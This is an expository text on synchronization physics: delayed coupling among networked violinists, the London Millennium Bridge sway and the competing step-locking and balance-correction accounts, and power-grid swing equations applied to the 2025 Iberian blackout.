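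In other runs, the team kept the coupling at 0.5 and slowly increased the delay before players heard each other. Two players first slowed down, which kept the delay short compared with the phrase. Then one ignored the other and returned to the original tempo. When the delay reached about half the length of the phrase, they could follow each other again, half a phrase apart. As the delay grew further, they kept slowing down, so the phrase stayed twice as long as the delay.

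In a ring with an odd number of players, neighbours cannot all be half a phrase apart. Groups of three and five solved this by ignoring one connection, which turned the ring into a line. In the preprint of the study, Shahal, Wurzberg and colleagues (2019) compare the players with simulated Kuramoto oscillators. The ordinary oscillators changed their period by at most 15%, whereas the players changed theirs by up to a factor of three. The oscillators also did not reproduce the behaviour of the odd rings. The simulations matched the players' behaviour once the oscillators had a wider range of tempos and could drop connections, whether they dropped them at random or kept those to similar players.

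A follow-up suggests that slowing down is less of a problem for the Kuramoto model than ignoring a neighbour. Schniderman, Avraham and colleagues (2023), in *How synchronized human networks escape local minima*, arranged players in a ring in which each heard only one neighbour. In one run, the tempo fell from 60 to about 6 beats a minute as the delay grew, and Kuramoto oscillators with delay fitted the slowdown well. If all players are in step, each hears the neighbour's position from a time Δt ago, so the neighbour seems to lag behind. Their common frequency Ω then satisfies

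$$\Omega=\omega-K\sin(\Omega\,\Delta t)$$

An oscillator can therefore slow down by at most K. Slowing by 90% requires K to be at least 0.9ω, much stronger than the weak coupling that Kuramoto's equation assumes.

Players also responded in ways that the basic model does not include. In one run, four players slowed down until they all held the same note for 20 seconds, and started again when one of them stopped following a neighbour. In another, one player stopped until the others had found a stable pattern, then rejoined.

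The players' natural tempos probably mattered little in these delay experiments. *One-way dependent clusters and stability of cluster synchronization in directed networks*, which uses the violinists as an example, reports that Shahal and colleagues modelled them with natural frequencies between 0.25 and 0.3 cycles per second and a coupling of 0.2. The differences in natural frequency were small compared with the coupling, so the delay was the main obstacle to playing in step. A coupling setting can also overstate the actual influence between players. When a player ignored a neighbour, the neighbour's influence fell to almost nothing, although the volume in the headphones stayed the same. A language-model agent may likewise receive a message and disregard it.

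### Changing coupling and diversity separately

| Population | Coupling | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving wires | Adjustable with resistors | Measurable without coupling, and adjustable |
| Beads coupled by light | Adjustable by computer | Measurable under uniform light; experimenters select the beads |
| Beads in a stirred solution | Depends on bead density and chemical exchange | Some beads do not oscillate alone |
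| Metronomes on a board | Calculable from masses and frequency | Measurable off the board, and adjustable |
| Concert audiences | Unknown | Known only from students clapping alone |
| Violinists | Adjustable by volume, but players can ignore it | Measurable without coupling, but not adjustable by the experimenter |

When experimenters can control natural frequencies and coupling independently, they can test Kuramoto's formula by doubling every difference in natural frequency. The formula predicts that the critical coupling will also double. They can check this without converting resistance, light or volume into Kuramoto's units, because the conversion factor cancels in the ratio. The wires and the light-coupled beads are well suited to this test. With applause, experimenters can check only the direction of the effect, because the coupling is unknown and may change with the rate of clapping.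 With violinists, the critical coupling might not double even if the formula is correct for a fixed coupling, because players who find it harder to follow a neighbour may stop listening.

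## Footbridges that sway under crowds

Engineers measured how many people it took to make the London Millennium Bridge sway and how hard they pushed. Walkers who are out of step can produce much the same measurements, so the measurements alone don't show that the walkers synchronized like metronomes on a shared board, as popular accounts often describe.

### The opening and the crowd tests

The Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, 333 metres long, opened on 10 June 2000. Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, by two engineers from Arup, which designed the structure, reports that up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with up to 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed from side to side when it was crowded, and the sway died down when people left or stopped walking. When the sway was strong, people had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades,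 which kept the sway from growing further. The bridge closed two days after it opened.

*The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) describes the research that followed. Arup studied people walking on moving surfaces in laboratories and, from July 2000, groups walking on the bridge. In a test on the north span that December, the number of walkers rose in steps while instruments recorded the deck's motion. The deck lurched only after a critical number of people had joined, around 165 according to Science News' *Why the wiggle in a crowd’s walk can put a wobble*.

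From the recorded motion, Arup calculated that each walker drove the deck with an average sideways force F proportional to the deck's sideways velocity V, so F = kV. Low and Burnton propose k = 300 newtons per metre per second in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*. With this value, each walker pushes the deck left with about 30 newtons when it is moving left at 0.1 metres per second. According to *Vibration of the London Millennium Footbridge*, Arup had people walk at the speed that resonated with each span, so the measurements may not apply at other walking speeds.

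A force of this kind leads directly to a critical number. The bridge's own damping, which comes from friction and similar losses, opposes the motion with a force c₀V. If N walkers each add kV in the direction of motion, sway dies away while Nk is less than c₀ and grows once Nk exceeds it. The critical number in Low and Burnton is

$$N_L=\frac{c_0}{\mu k}$$

where μ allows for people standing where the deck moves less, and is 0.5 for a crowd spread evenly along a typical span. The threshold is sharp and does not depend on how large the sway is, because doubling the sway quadruples both the energy that walkers supply and the energy that damping removes. It applies whatever makes people push along with the deck.

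The formula's accuracy depends on the accuracy of c₀. Two later models of the north span use values of 11,000 and 29,251 kilograms per second, and with these the formula gives 73 and 195 walkers. The observed number lies between the two.

Arup would have had to make the centre span more than ten times as stiff to stop the sway by stiffening it. The firm chose to add damping instead and installed 37 fluid dampers. Douglas Taylor, whose company made the dampers, reports in *Damper Retrofit of the London Millennium Footbridge* that they raised the damping from about 0.5% of the critical level to 20%. Critical damping is the minimum needed to stop a structure from oscillating. When 2,000 people crossed together in January 2002, the peak sideways acceleration was 0.006 g, compared with 0.25 g on the opening day. The bridge reopened the next month.

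Arup's engineers wrote that the swaying starts when a chance correlation between people's steps moves the deck a little. In their account, people then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the deck, so their steps reinforce its motion. The engineers also called pedestrians "negative dampers" because each one cancels part of the bridge's damping. The later dispute is about whether people have to fall into step before they can act as negative dampers.

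### Walkers as oscillators

Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues (2005), in *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge*, built a version of Kuramoto's model in which people do fall into step. A walker's cycle is one left and one right step, which takes about a second. At phase θ, the walker pushes the deck sideways with a force G sin θ. A deck that sways with amplitude A and phase ψ in turn shifts the walker's timing:

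$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\omega_i+C A\sin(\psi-\theta_i+\alpha)$$

Here ω_i is the walker's natural frequency and C is a walker's sensitivity to the sway. The team set the lag α to a quarter of a cycle, the value at which walkers drive the deck most efficiently. In this model, walkers affect one another only through the deck.

We can find the critical crowd size from Kuramoto's threshold. If the crowd has order r, its total sideways force has amplitude NGr. At its resonant frequency Ω₀, the deck settles where damping balances this force, at an amplitude of NGr/(c₀Ω₀). The pull on each walker is C times that amplitude, so it has Kuramoto's form Kr, with

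$$K=\frac{NGC}{c_0\,\Omega_0}$$

Every additional walker therefore raises the coupling. Order appears when K reaches 2/(πg(Ω₀)), where g is the density of natural walking frequencies, and so

$$N_c=\frac{2\,c_0\,\Omega_0}{\pi\,G\,C\,g(\Omega_0)}$$

For the north span, Strogatz and colleagues took c₀ as 11,000 kilograms per second, G as 30 newtons and the resonant frequency as 1.03 hertz (cycles per second). Walking frequencies had a standard deviation of 0.1 hertz. With C = 16 per metre per second, N_c is 148.

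Below the critical number of walkers, people stay out of step and do no net work on the deck. *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* describes how, above that number, the bridge starts to wobble and walkers fall into step at the same time, with each effect strengthening the other.

Nobody had measured C, so the team chose the value that best reproduced the crowd test. The model's agreement with the observed number of walkers is therefore not evidence for it. Its other results are more informative. The model gives a typical sway of about 20 mm, as the test did before the organisers stopped it for safety, and a force roughly proportional to the deck's velocity, as Arup had found. But the simulated sway took two to three times as long to build up as the real one. The team suggests this is partly because people push harder as the deck moves more, which the model leaves out.

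Strogatz and colleagues also proposed measuring C independently by putting one person at a time on a platform that moves at a fixed amplitude and frequency, and recording how their footfalls shift. This is the same kind of experiment as showing a single firefly a blinking LED.

### Staying upright on a moving deck

Four days after the Millennium Bridge opened, the physicist Brian Josephson argued in a letter that the problem had little to do with people walking in step. He compared the bridge to a small boat in which several people stand up at once. They move to keep their balance, and their movements make the rocking worse. London SE1's *What made the Millennium Bridge so wobbly?* reported a study of a similar idea eight years after the opening.

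Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general theory in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*. Allan McRobie, a co-author, had also worked on the 2005 model. The paper calls the view that synchronization caused the sway "wildly inaccurate, at best misguided".

Even people who are out of step can together push a moving deck in the direction it is already going. Suppose two walkers put a foot down at the same moment, one to the left of the body and the other to the right. Each leg leans, so each foot pushes outwards, and on a still deck the two forces cancel. If the deck moves left while both feet are on it, the walkers' bodies lag behind because of their inertia. The leg planted on the left then leans more and pushes left harder, while the leg planted on the right leans less and pushes right more weakly. The net force on the deck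 is therefore to the left.

The regular part of each walker's force depends on which foot is down and cancels across the crowd. The deck's motion changes the force in the same direction for everyone, so these changes add up. The change follows the deck's velocity rather than its position because it depends on how far the deck has moved since the foot landed, and that distance resets with each step.

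The size of the effect can be estimated roughly for a person of 77 kilograms with legs 1.17 metres long. Each millimetre of extra lean changes the sideways force by about 0.64 newtons. A step lasts about 0.56 seconds, so a deck moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 56 mm during the step. Its average displacement over the step is 28 mm, which adds an average of 18 newtons. Dividing by the deck's speed gives 180 newtons per metre per second, the same order of magnitude as Arup's k. This assumes that the body stays fixed in space and the deck moves in one direction throughout the step.

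### The critical number without synchronization

Let σ be the amount that one walker adds to the bridge's damping, averaged over many steps. It is negative if the walker feeds energy to the deck. With N walkers whose average contribution is σ̄, the total damping is

$$c_T=c_0+N\bar\sigma$$

A deck of mass M then sways with an amplitude that changes in proportion to $e^{-c_T t/2M}$. The amplitude shrinks if c_T is positive and grows if it is negative. The change comes at c_T = 0, which gives

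$$N_{\text{crit}}=-\frac{c_0}{\bar\sigma}$$

This is Arup's threshold again, with −σ̄ in place of μk. What Belykh and colleagues add is a way to calculate σ̄ from a model of how people walk. They divide each walker's contribution into three components:

- σ₁ is the direct effect of the deck's velocity on the force from the foot, with the timing of steps unchanged. The leaning legs above are an example.
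- σ₂ comes from changes in the timing of the walker's side-to-side motion.
- σ₃ comes from changes in the walker's forward motion.

The team simulated three kinds of walker on a deck with the properties of the north span. In all three, each leg is modeled as a rigid strut with the body balanced on top, and walkers adjust where they put their feet or how they move to stay upright. The simplest kind keeps a fixed rhythm whatever the deck does, so it cannot synchronize with the deck. The second kind changes the timing of a step slightly when the deck forces it to step wider or narrower. The third strongly tends to synchronize with the deck. The team added one person every 20 seconds in one set of runs and every 10 seconds in another.

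In the main runs, large sway began when c_T fell below zero, even with fixed-rhythm walkers, for whom σ₁ is the only component. For these walkers, an exact formula that Belykh and colleagues reproduce gives σ̄ as about −202 kilograms per second. With c₀ = 29,251, the critical number of walkers is 145. With the damping assumed in 2005 it would be 54, so the thresholds of the two models are not directly comparable. Where walkers could adjust their timing, σ₂ also contributed, especially for those with a strong tendency to lock. The forward component σ₃ had little effect.

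The order parameter r rose only after the deck was moving noticeably. An earlier simulation by some of the same researchers, described in Science News, also showed wobbling just before lockstep. Belykh and colleagues conclude that step-locking is usually a consequence of the sway. In most of their runs, locking then limited the sway. The deck's amplitude kept growing with the fixed-rhythm walkers but levelled off with the others. In extreme cases locking made the sway worse, and walkers can also lock at a phase where they take energy out of the deck.

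The simulations do not fully support the abstract's claim that negative damping is "always the trigger." The derivation assumes that no walker has exactly the deck's frequency. When Belykh and colleagues gave every walker that frequency, the formula still predicted the onset accurately for the first two kinds of walker, but not for the third kind, who had a strong tendency to lock and synchronized completely. The earlier analysis of this third kind, which kept the crowd at a fixed size for a long time instead of adding people one by one, had supported the synchronization account with some caveats.

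### Evidence from other bridges and treadmills

The two accounts differ most clearly for decks whose frequency is far from walking pace. On the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, accelerometers recorded what happened as crowds came back from a balloon festival. As Belykh and colleagues report, the deck swayed at 0.53 and 0.77 hertz at the same time, and neither frequency matched the average walking rate. A person who normally takes two steps a second, and so completes one walking cycle, would have to walk at almost half speed to lock to the slower sway. On the Millennium Bridge too, Ingenia reports more frequent sway at 0.77 hertz on the south span and 0.49 hertz on the centre span than at 1.05 hertz on the north span. (The north span is also the shortest and holds the fewest people.)

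People may still follow a slow deck with their bodies but not their feet. In the tests at 0.48 hertz, Low and Burnton report a "snaking walk", in which people keep a fast step while their bodies weave from side to side at the deck's frequency. Belykh and colleagues warn that videos of the opening day show heads and shoulders moving together, and say they know of no footage that establishes the same for feet. Anyone measuring r on a bridge therefore has to choose between the phase of the feet and that of the upper body.

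Slow decks are also a problem for the balance account. For a deck at 0.53 hertz and walkers at 0.9 hertz, the exact formula for fixed-rhythm walkers gives a positive σ̄, so these walkers would reduce the sway. The result depends on how people choose where to step. In an example at 0.4 hertz, simulated walkers who adjusted their steps to their speed relative to the deck took energy out of it, while those who adjusted to their speed relative to the ground put energy in. A virtual-reality laboratory experiment gives some support to the second rule, but Belykh and colleagues call the evidence limited. According to the University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained*, the team hoped to study individual biomechanics in more detail, along with interactions between pedestrians in a crowd.

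Direct evidence of step-locking is sparse. On Japan's Toda Park Bridge, which carried up to 2,000 people, researchers estimated from video that at most 20% walked in step with the deck. The 2005 model has difficulty explaining so low a share unless the crowd was almost exactly at the critical size or the sway had not had time to develop. In that model, only walkers whose step frequency is close to the deck's lock at first, but a crowd 10% above the critical size would eventually have about 63% of its members locked. A share of 20% would require a crowd less than 1% above the critical size.

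Measurements from the Millennium Bridge showed that the sideways force from pedestrians was correlated with the deck's motion, but their vertical force was random. This suggests that most feet were not landing in time with the deck, since that would probably have given the vertical force a rhythm too.

It's hard to tell from a recording whether sway or step-locking came first. In the 2005 model, a sway of about 4.5 mm corresponds to an r of 0.07, which 150 people would produce by chance. An observer would therefore notice the sway before they could detect the step-locking that supposedly accompanied it.

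The sway of the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal had a sharp onset. Doubling the crowd from 73 to 145 people raised the peak acceleration sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2 metres per second squared. Both accounts predict such a rise. They also predict the test result in *Long span steel pedestrian bridge at Singapore Changi Airport* (2004), where sideways vibration increased steadily while 150 people walked around for several minutes. Low and Burnton note that the Millennium Bridge did not always begin to sway as soon as the crowd passed the critical number, as though the sway needed a trigger. Slow growth near the threshold could give the same impression. With 16 people more than the critical number, the sway would take 200 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7 in the 2005 model and about 70 seconds with the fixed-rhythm walkers.

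Treadmills that move from side to side provide a more direct test, because the experimenter controls the motion and a single walker cannot change it. The part of the walker's force in phase with the treadmill's velocity gives that person's σ without a crowd. Belykh and colleagues cite several such experiments, which confirmed the balance theory's prediction that people take energy out of the motion at some combinations of walking and deck frequency. The fixed-rhythm model also reproduced features of four independent experimental studies.

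Deliberately walking in step increases a footbridge's sway. On the Simone de Beauvoir footbridge in Paris, 80 to 100 people produced a sway of 0.03 metres when 20 of them walked in step and 0.06 metres when 60 did, so tripling the number in step doubled the sway. People who fall into step on a moving bridge can therefore add to its sway even if they did not start it.

The evidence favours balance corrections as the usual trigger, especially on bridges that sway at frequencies far from walking pace. It is weaker for bridges that sway at close to walking pace, where people correct their balance and may also adjust their timing, and where few researchers have recorded individual footfalls.

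### Inferring synchronization from a threshold

The success of the dampers does not decide between the two accounts, because the critical number is proportional to c₀ in both. Raising the damping from 0.5% to 20% makes it 40 times as large whether or not people lock their steps. Other changes would distinguish them:

| Change or measurement | Step-locking as the cause | Balance corrections as the cause |
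|---|---|---|
| Double the bridge's damping | Critical number doubles | Critical number doubles |
| Double the spread of walking frequencies | Critical number doubles | Critical number changes only if σ̄ changes |
| Record footfalls as the sway begins | Order grows with the sway | Footfalls are still out of step |
| Find the most dangerous walking frequency | Equal to the deck's | Lower than the deck's in the simulations |

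The row on frequency spread matters most for predicting lockstep from diversity. In the 2005 model, as in Kuramoto's, more varied frequencies make synchronization harder, so a more varied crowd is safer. If balance corrections cause the sway, variety gives little protection, because each person contributes separately and the bridge becomes unstable when the contributions add up to more than its damping.

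A sharp threshold in the number of participants therefore does not show that they synchronized. It can arise whenever a shared state tends to settle and each participant, on average, pushes it slightly further in the direction it is already moving. Belykh and colleagues suggest that economic booms and busts may arise this way. Similarly, a price could begin to swing once enough trading programs were active, even if they placed their orders at unrelated times. An investigator would need the timing of each program's orders, as well as the price, to tell whether the programs had synchronized.

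## Power grids and the dynamics of their frequency

The generators of a working power grid already turn in step, unlike pedestrians walking onto a footbridge, who start out of step. Operators bring each new generator up to speed and match its phase to the grid's before they connect it. The practical concern for a grid is therefore how it loses order, while Kuramoto's threshold describes how a population first becomes ordered.

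### Why generators turn in step

The voltage in an alternating-current grid repeatedly reverses direction, completing 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America. In a conventional power station, a turbine turns a magnet inside coils of wire. Each turn of the simplest kind of magnet produces one cycle, so 50 hertz corresponds to 3,000 turns a minute.

The power flowing along a line depends on the phase difference between its ends. If one generator ran at 50.5 Hz while the rest ran at 50 Hz, it would gain a full cycle on them every two seconds. It would push power into the grid for half of that time and draw it out for the other half. On average it would deliver almost nothing, and the large currents could damage it, so protective devices would disconnect it.

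A grid needs a common frequency. *Decentralization can hinder frequency synchronization in power grids through multiple phase transitions* (2026) points out that the phases need not be equal, and no power would flow if they were. The usual order parameter r, which is based on phases, is therefore a poor measure of a grid's health, and the paper uses one based on frequencies instead.

The frequency also shows whether generation matches consumption. If consumers draw more power than the power stations supply, the rotating machines make up the difference from their kinetic energy and slow down. *Spatio-temporal complexity of power-grid frequency fluctuations* (2021) reports that simultaneous readings from different places in one grid are practically identical over periods longer than about 5 to 10 seconds but can differ over shorter periods.

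### The swing equation

*Analysis of a power grid using a Kuramoto-like model* (Filatrella, Nielsen and Pedersen, 2007) derives the equation of motion from a balance of power. The power entering a machine must equal the sum of the power dissipated by friction, the power that speeds up the rotor, and the power that leaves along the lines.

Write a machine's phase as Ωt + θ, where Ω is the grid's standard frequency and θ is the machine's lead over it. Let I be the rotor's moment of inertia and f its friction coefficient. If the machine's speed stays close to Ω, the three terms are:

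- Friction dissipates f times the speed squared, which is close to fΩ² + 2fΩ dθ/dt.
- The rotor's energy, ½I times the speed squared, changes at a rate close to IΩ d²θ/dt².
- The line from machine i to machine j carries K_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j), where K_ij is the most that the line can carry.

Setting their sum equal to the incoming power and rearranging gives the swing equation:

$$M\frac{d^2\theta_i}{dt^2}+c\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=P_i+\sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

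Here M = IΩ measures inertia and c = 2fΩ measures damping. P_i is the machine's power minus the constant friction loss fΩ², and is negative for consumers.

Without the first term, this is Kuramoto's equation on a network, with P_i/c as the natural frequency and K_ij/c as the coupling strength. Diversity is then the spread of power among the nodes. The distribution of power has two peaks because generators have positive P and consumers have negative P. Filatrella and colleagues also assume that the voltage has the same magnitude everywhere, which matters for the blackout described below.

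### One generator and one consumer

Suppose a generator sends power P to one consumer over a line of capacity K. In a steady state the generator's lead δ satisfies

$$P=K\sin\delta$$

Since a sine never exceeds 1, a steady state exists only if P is at most K. This is the same limit as for two people clapping at different rates. If P is greater than K, the generator can't send out all the power it receives, so it speeds up while the consumer slows down.

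| P/K | Lead δ | Extra power per extra degree of lead, compared with an unloaded line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30° | 87% |
| 0.9 | 64° | 44% |
| 0.99 | 82° | 14% |
| 1 | 90° | 0% |

The last column measures how strongly the line pulls the generator back after a small disturbance. This pull disappears at 90°. But the generator runs at exactly 50 Hz in every row, so an operator can't tell from the frequency that the limit is near and has to measure the angles instead.

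At P/K = 0.5 the equation has a second solution, with a lead of 150°, but that state is unstable. If the lead grows a little further, the line carries less power, so the generator speeds up and its lead grows even more. A large enough disturbance can therefore throw a generator out of step even when its line is only half loaded.

### A condition for a whole network

In a real grid, power divides among many routes. Dörfler, Chertkov and Bullo (2012), in *Synchronization in Complex Oscillator Networks and Smart Grids*, propose a condition that covers all of them at once:

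$$\max_{\text{lines }ij}\,|x_i-x_j|\;\le\;\sin\delta_{\max},\qquad x=L^{\dagger}P$$

P lists the power at each node, adjusted so that the powers add up to zero. L is the network's Laplacian matrix. Its diagonal entry for each node is the total capacity of the lines that meet there, and its entry for each pair of connected nodes is minus the capacity of their line. Multiplying P by L†, a form of inverse of L, gives the angles x that the nodes would have if each line carried K_ij times the angle difference instead of its sine. If the difference in x across every line is at most sin δ_max, where δ_max can be any limit below 90°, the condition predicts a stable synchronized state with an angle difference of at most δ_max across any line.

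The condition is somewhat cautious for a triangle of three lines, each with capacity 1, in which a generator at one corner sends power P to a consumer at another, both directly and through the third corner. In the simplified calculation, the direct line carries two-thirds of the power, so the condition holds as long as P is below 1.5. In the full equations, all angles can stay below 90° until P reaches 1.71. The two routes could together carry 2 units if they were independent, but the angle across the direct line must equal the sum of the two angles along the other route, so when the direct line reaches 90°, each of the other two lines is only at 45°.

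For a population in which everyone influences everyone equally, the condition requires K to exceed the difference between the highest and lowest natural frequencies. This is exact for two equal groups at the extremes. For a uniform spread from −γ to γ, it requires K to exceed 2γ, although the population locks at 4γ/π, or about 1.27γ. If the spread had a single rounded peak, Kuramoto's critical coupling would be of little use to a grid operator, because most units still drift just above it and a grid needs all its generators synchronized.

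Dörfler and colleagues proved the condition for several kinds of network. They also tested it on 1.2 million random networks and estimated that it is correct with a probability of 99.97%. For each of ten standard test grids, with between 9 and 2,383 nodes, they made 1,000 variants by randomly changing half the loads and a third of the generators. Whenever a variant met the condition, a synchronized state existed. The average error in the largest angle was about 1.2° for one grid and below 0.3° for the others. The grid tests were not very demanding, because the largest angle averaged between 7° and 25°, a range in which the sine and the straight line that replaces it differ by at most about 3%.

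A more demanding test started with one generator out of service and then raised demand in one region of a test grid. The condition predicted that a particular line would reach its heat limit when demand had risen by 22.20%, and in the simulation the grid lost synchrony at 22.33%. The angle across the line was only about 11°, far below the 90° at which the sine peaks, so the grid lost synchrony because the line disconnected at its heat limit.

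The condition fails for some specially constructed networks, and it assumes that lines lose no energy and that voltages are constant. It also covers only whether a synchronized state exists and survives small disturbances. Dörfler and colleagues show that inertia affects neither of these. However, inertia matters a great deal after a large disturbance.

### Staying in step and regaining it

A generator connected to a large grid obeys the same equation as a pendulum with a constant twisting force on its axle. If the force is moderate, the pendulum can hang still at an angle. But if someone sets it spinning, its momentum may carry it over the top again and again, with the twisting force replacing the energy lost to friction. The spinning pendulum corresponds to a generator that has lost synchrony with the grid and keeps slipping by whole cycles.

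The energy balance gives the condition for this. During one slip the source supplies an energy of 2πP. With light damping, a rotor that only just gets over the top loses 8c√(K/M) to friction. Slipping can therefore continue if

$$P>\frac{4c}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{K}{M}}$$

With K = 1, c = 1 and M = 10, the right side is 0.40. A generator with P = 0.5 can run steadily with a lead of 30°, but if it has already lost step it will keep slipping, so even a single unit shows hysteresis. To recover, it needs less power, a stronger line or a push of the right kind. With very little inertia, the generator would always recover, because it would have too little momentum to carry it past the steady angle.

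Filatrella and colleagues simulated a small grid in which two generators supply 1 unit of power each to a consumer that takes 2. The grid recovered after the consumer briefly took 3 units. But when the consumer took 3.5 units for the same length of time, the grid never recovered, even though demand had returned to 2 and the lines were intact.

In a population, the effect shows up as two thresholds. Olmi, Navas and colleagues (2014), in *Hysteretic transitions in the Kuramoto model with inertia*, simulated 500 oscillators with inertia while slowly raising K and then lowering it. Order jumped to a finite value at about K = 2 on the way up and persisted to a lower K on the way down. For a very large population with a Lorentzian spread of half-width γ, disorder becomes unstable at

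$$K_c=2\gamma(1+m\gamma)$$

where m is the inertia in units in which the damping is 1. With γ = 0.5 the threshold is 1 without inertia, 2 at m = 2 and 4 at m = 6. The lower threshold, at which an ordered population falls apart, hardly changes once inertia is moderately large. More inertia therefore widens the range in which a population can stay in step but could not get into step by itself. In finite populations the upper threshold stops rising at large inertia. *Bifurcations and singularities for coupled oscillators with inertia and frustration* (2016) proves that any inertia, however small, can turn a continuous transition into an abrupt one, though in other models it can do the reverse.

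These simulations mostly connect every unit to every other, but Olmi and colleagues also found hysteresis in random networks with only a few links per oscillator. The review *The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015) describes a similar coexistence of normal operation and outage in a model of the British grid, but calls the model's assumptions unrealistic.

How a grid recovers from a disturbance may depend on where its strong connections are. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in French data that nodes with more power also tend to have stronger connections (*Explosive Synchronization in Inertial Kuramoto Models*). They then simulated 1,024 units and knocked the 256 most strongly connected ones out of step. If connection strength rose slowly with power, a synchronized core survived and the other units rejoined it one at a time. If it rose steeply, no large group survived at weak coupling,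 but at strong coupling the whole population recovered by merging. By their estimates, the French grid lies near the boundary between these cases or on the side of gradual recovery. Their model uses average connections instead of the actual map of lines, so it can't show which regions would separate from each other.

### What the frequency records show

Adding up the swing equations of all the machines makes the power flows between them cancel. What remains is the imbalance ΔP between generation and consumption, which changes the total energy E of the turning machines. Because E is proportional to the square of the frequency F, the frequency at first changes at the rate

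$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\frac{F\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Suppose a 50 Hz grid stores 150 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotors and suddenly loses 3 gigawatts of generation. Its frequency begins to fall by 0.5 Hz per second. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which convert direct current to alternating current and have no rotor to store energy. If solar panels and batteries had replaced half of the rotating machines, the frequency would begin to fall by 1 Hz per second, and automatic controls would have half as long to respond. Lower inertia therefore makes a grid's frequency less steady, although in the swing equation it also makes it easier for a slipping generator to resynchronize.

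In normal operation the frequency fluctuates by small amounts, but large deviations are more common than a Gaussian distribution would predict. *Non-Gaussian power grid frequency fluctuations characterized by Lévy-stable laws and superstatistics* (2018), by Schäfer and colleagues, describes the fluctuations with heavier-tailed distributions. In superstatistics, such tails can come from mixing ordinary fluctuations whose size changes over time. For example, suppose the fluctuations are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 millihertz half of the time and 30 the other half. Deviations larger than 90 millihertz then occur in about one reading in 740, compared with one in 17,500 for a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. An engineer who assumed a single Gaussian would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 20, even though the coupling between generators does not change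 in this example.

Electricity trading causes more regular deviations. Producers sell power for fixed intervals, such as an hour or a quarter of an hour, while demand changes smoothly. Suppose demand rises steadily by 6 gigawatts in an hour and power stations hold their output at each hour's average demand. They produce 3 gigawatts too little at the end of one hour and 3 too much at the start of the next, so the frequency swings from low to high as the hour changes. With quarter-hour intervals, the mismatch is only 0.75 gigawatts. Real power stations change their output more gradually, so the jump is less abrupt.

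Power stations change their output at the same moment when their contracts change, so the clock acts as a shared signal. We may not be able to identify the cause of a frequency change from the frequency alone. On the day of the Iberian blackout, the frequency changed abruptly by about 0.05 Hz at 12:30. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, listed the change of market interval, deliberate cuts in output and the disconnection of generators as possible explanations.

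### The Iberian blackout

Filatrella and colleagues describe blackouts such as New York's in 1965 as a sudden transition from a synchronized to an incoherent state. The blackout in Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 is a good test of that description because investigators have reconstructed it almost second by second. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the latest account, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). The report found no single cause and called the event the first blackout of its kind, due to excessive voltage.

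Power and frequency first oscillated at 0.63 Hz, from 12:03 to about 12:08. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes this to faulty controls at one solar plant, so it was a forced oscillation. A slower oscillation, at 0.21 Hz, followed between 12:19 and 12:22, in which the generators of Iberia swung against those of eastern Europe. This is a well-known natural motion of the European grid, and a swing equation for groups of generators can describe it.

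Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting high-voltage lines (Bialek counts ten, and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts eleven) and by reducing exports to France. These measures also raised the voltage because of reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth along a line in each cycle without delivering energy. Producing reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lines with little current produce more reactive power than they absorb. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations.

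After these measures the voltage was still within the permitted range, but little could stop a further rise. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts shortly after 12:32, and *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that this reduced the reactive power they absorbed by about 100 megavars. Some conventional power stations provided less voltage control than the rules required. Only about 58% of shunt reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, close to the level at which plants disconnect to protect themselves, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

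The disconnections began at 12:32:57, when plants near Granada producing 355 megawatts went offline. They had been absorbing 165 megavars, so the voltage rose for everything still connected. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) puts the voltage at about 418 kilovolts at 12:32:00 and 435.4 at 12:33:16, though Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the disconnection may have affected the second reading. Many small rooftop solar units also disconnected.

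Iberia lost synchrony with the rest of Europe late in the collapse, at 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection, as its frequency was falling. Protective devices opened the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco at 12:33:21. Automatic systems had meanwhile begun to cut off customers to restore the balance of power. According to Bialek, this further reduced the absorption of reactive power and pushed the voltage higher. He also thinks that the grid had more than enough inertia and that inertia played no part in the blackout.

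| Part of the event | Can a phase-oscillator model represent it? |
|---|---|
| Oscillation at 0.63 Hz | Only the grid's response, with the faulty plant added as an outside push |
| Oscillation at 0.21 Hz | Yes, as groups of generators swinging against one another |
| Voltage rise | No, because the model holds voltages constant |
| Disconnections | Only as losses of power that the modeller puts in by hand |
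| Loss of synchronism | Yes, once the losses of power are known |

The phase model would also have wrongly shown the grid becoming safer in the half hour before it collapsed. Reconnecting lines increases the total capacity between regions, and reducing exports lowers the power that must flow. Both generally improve the margin in the condition of Dörfler and colleagues. The overvoltage also improves it, because a line's capacity is proportional to the product of the voltages at its ends and rises by 18% if both go from 400 to 435 kilovolts. In the swing equation, cutting off customers is also the right response to a falling frequency.

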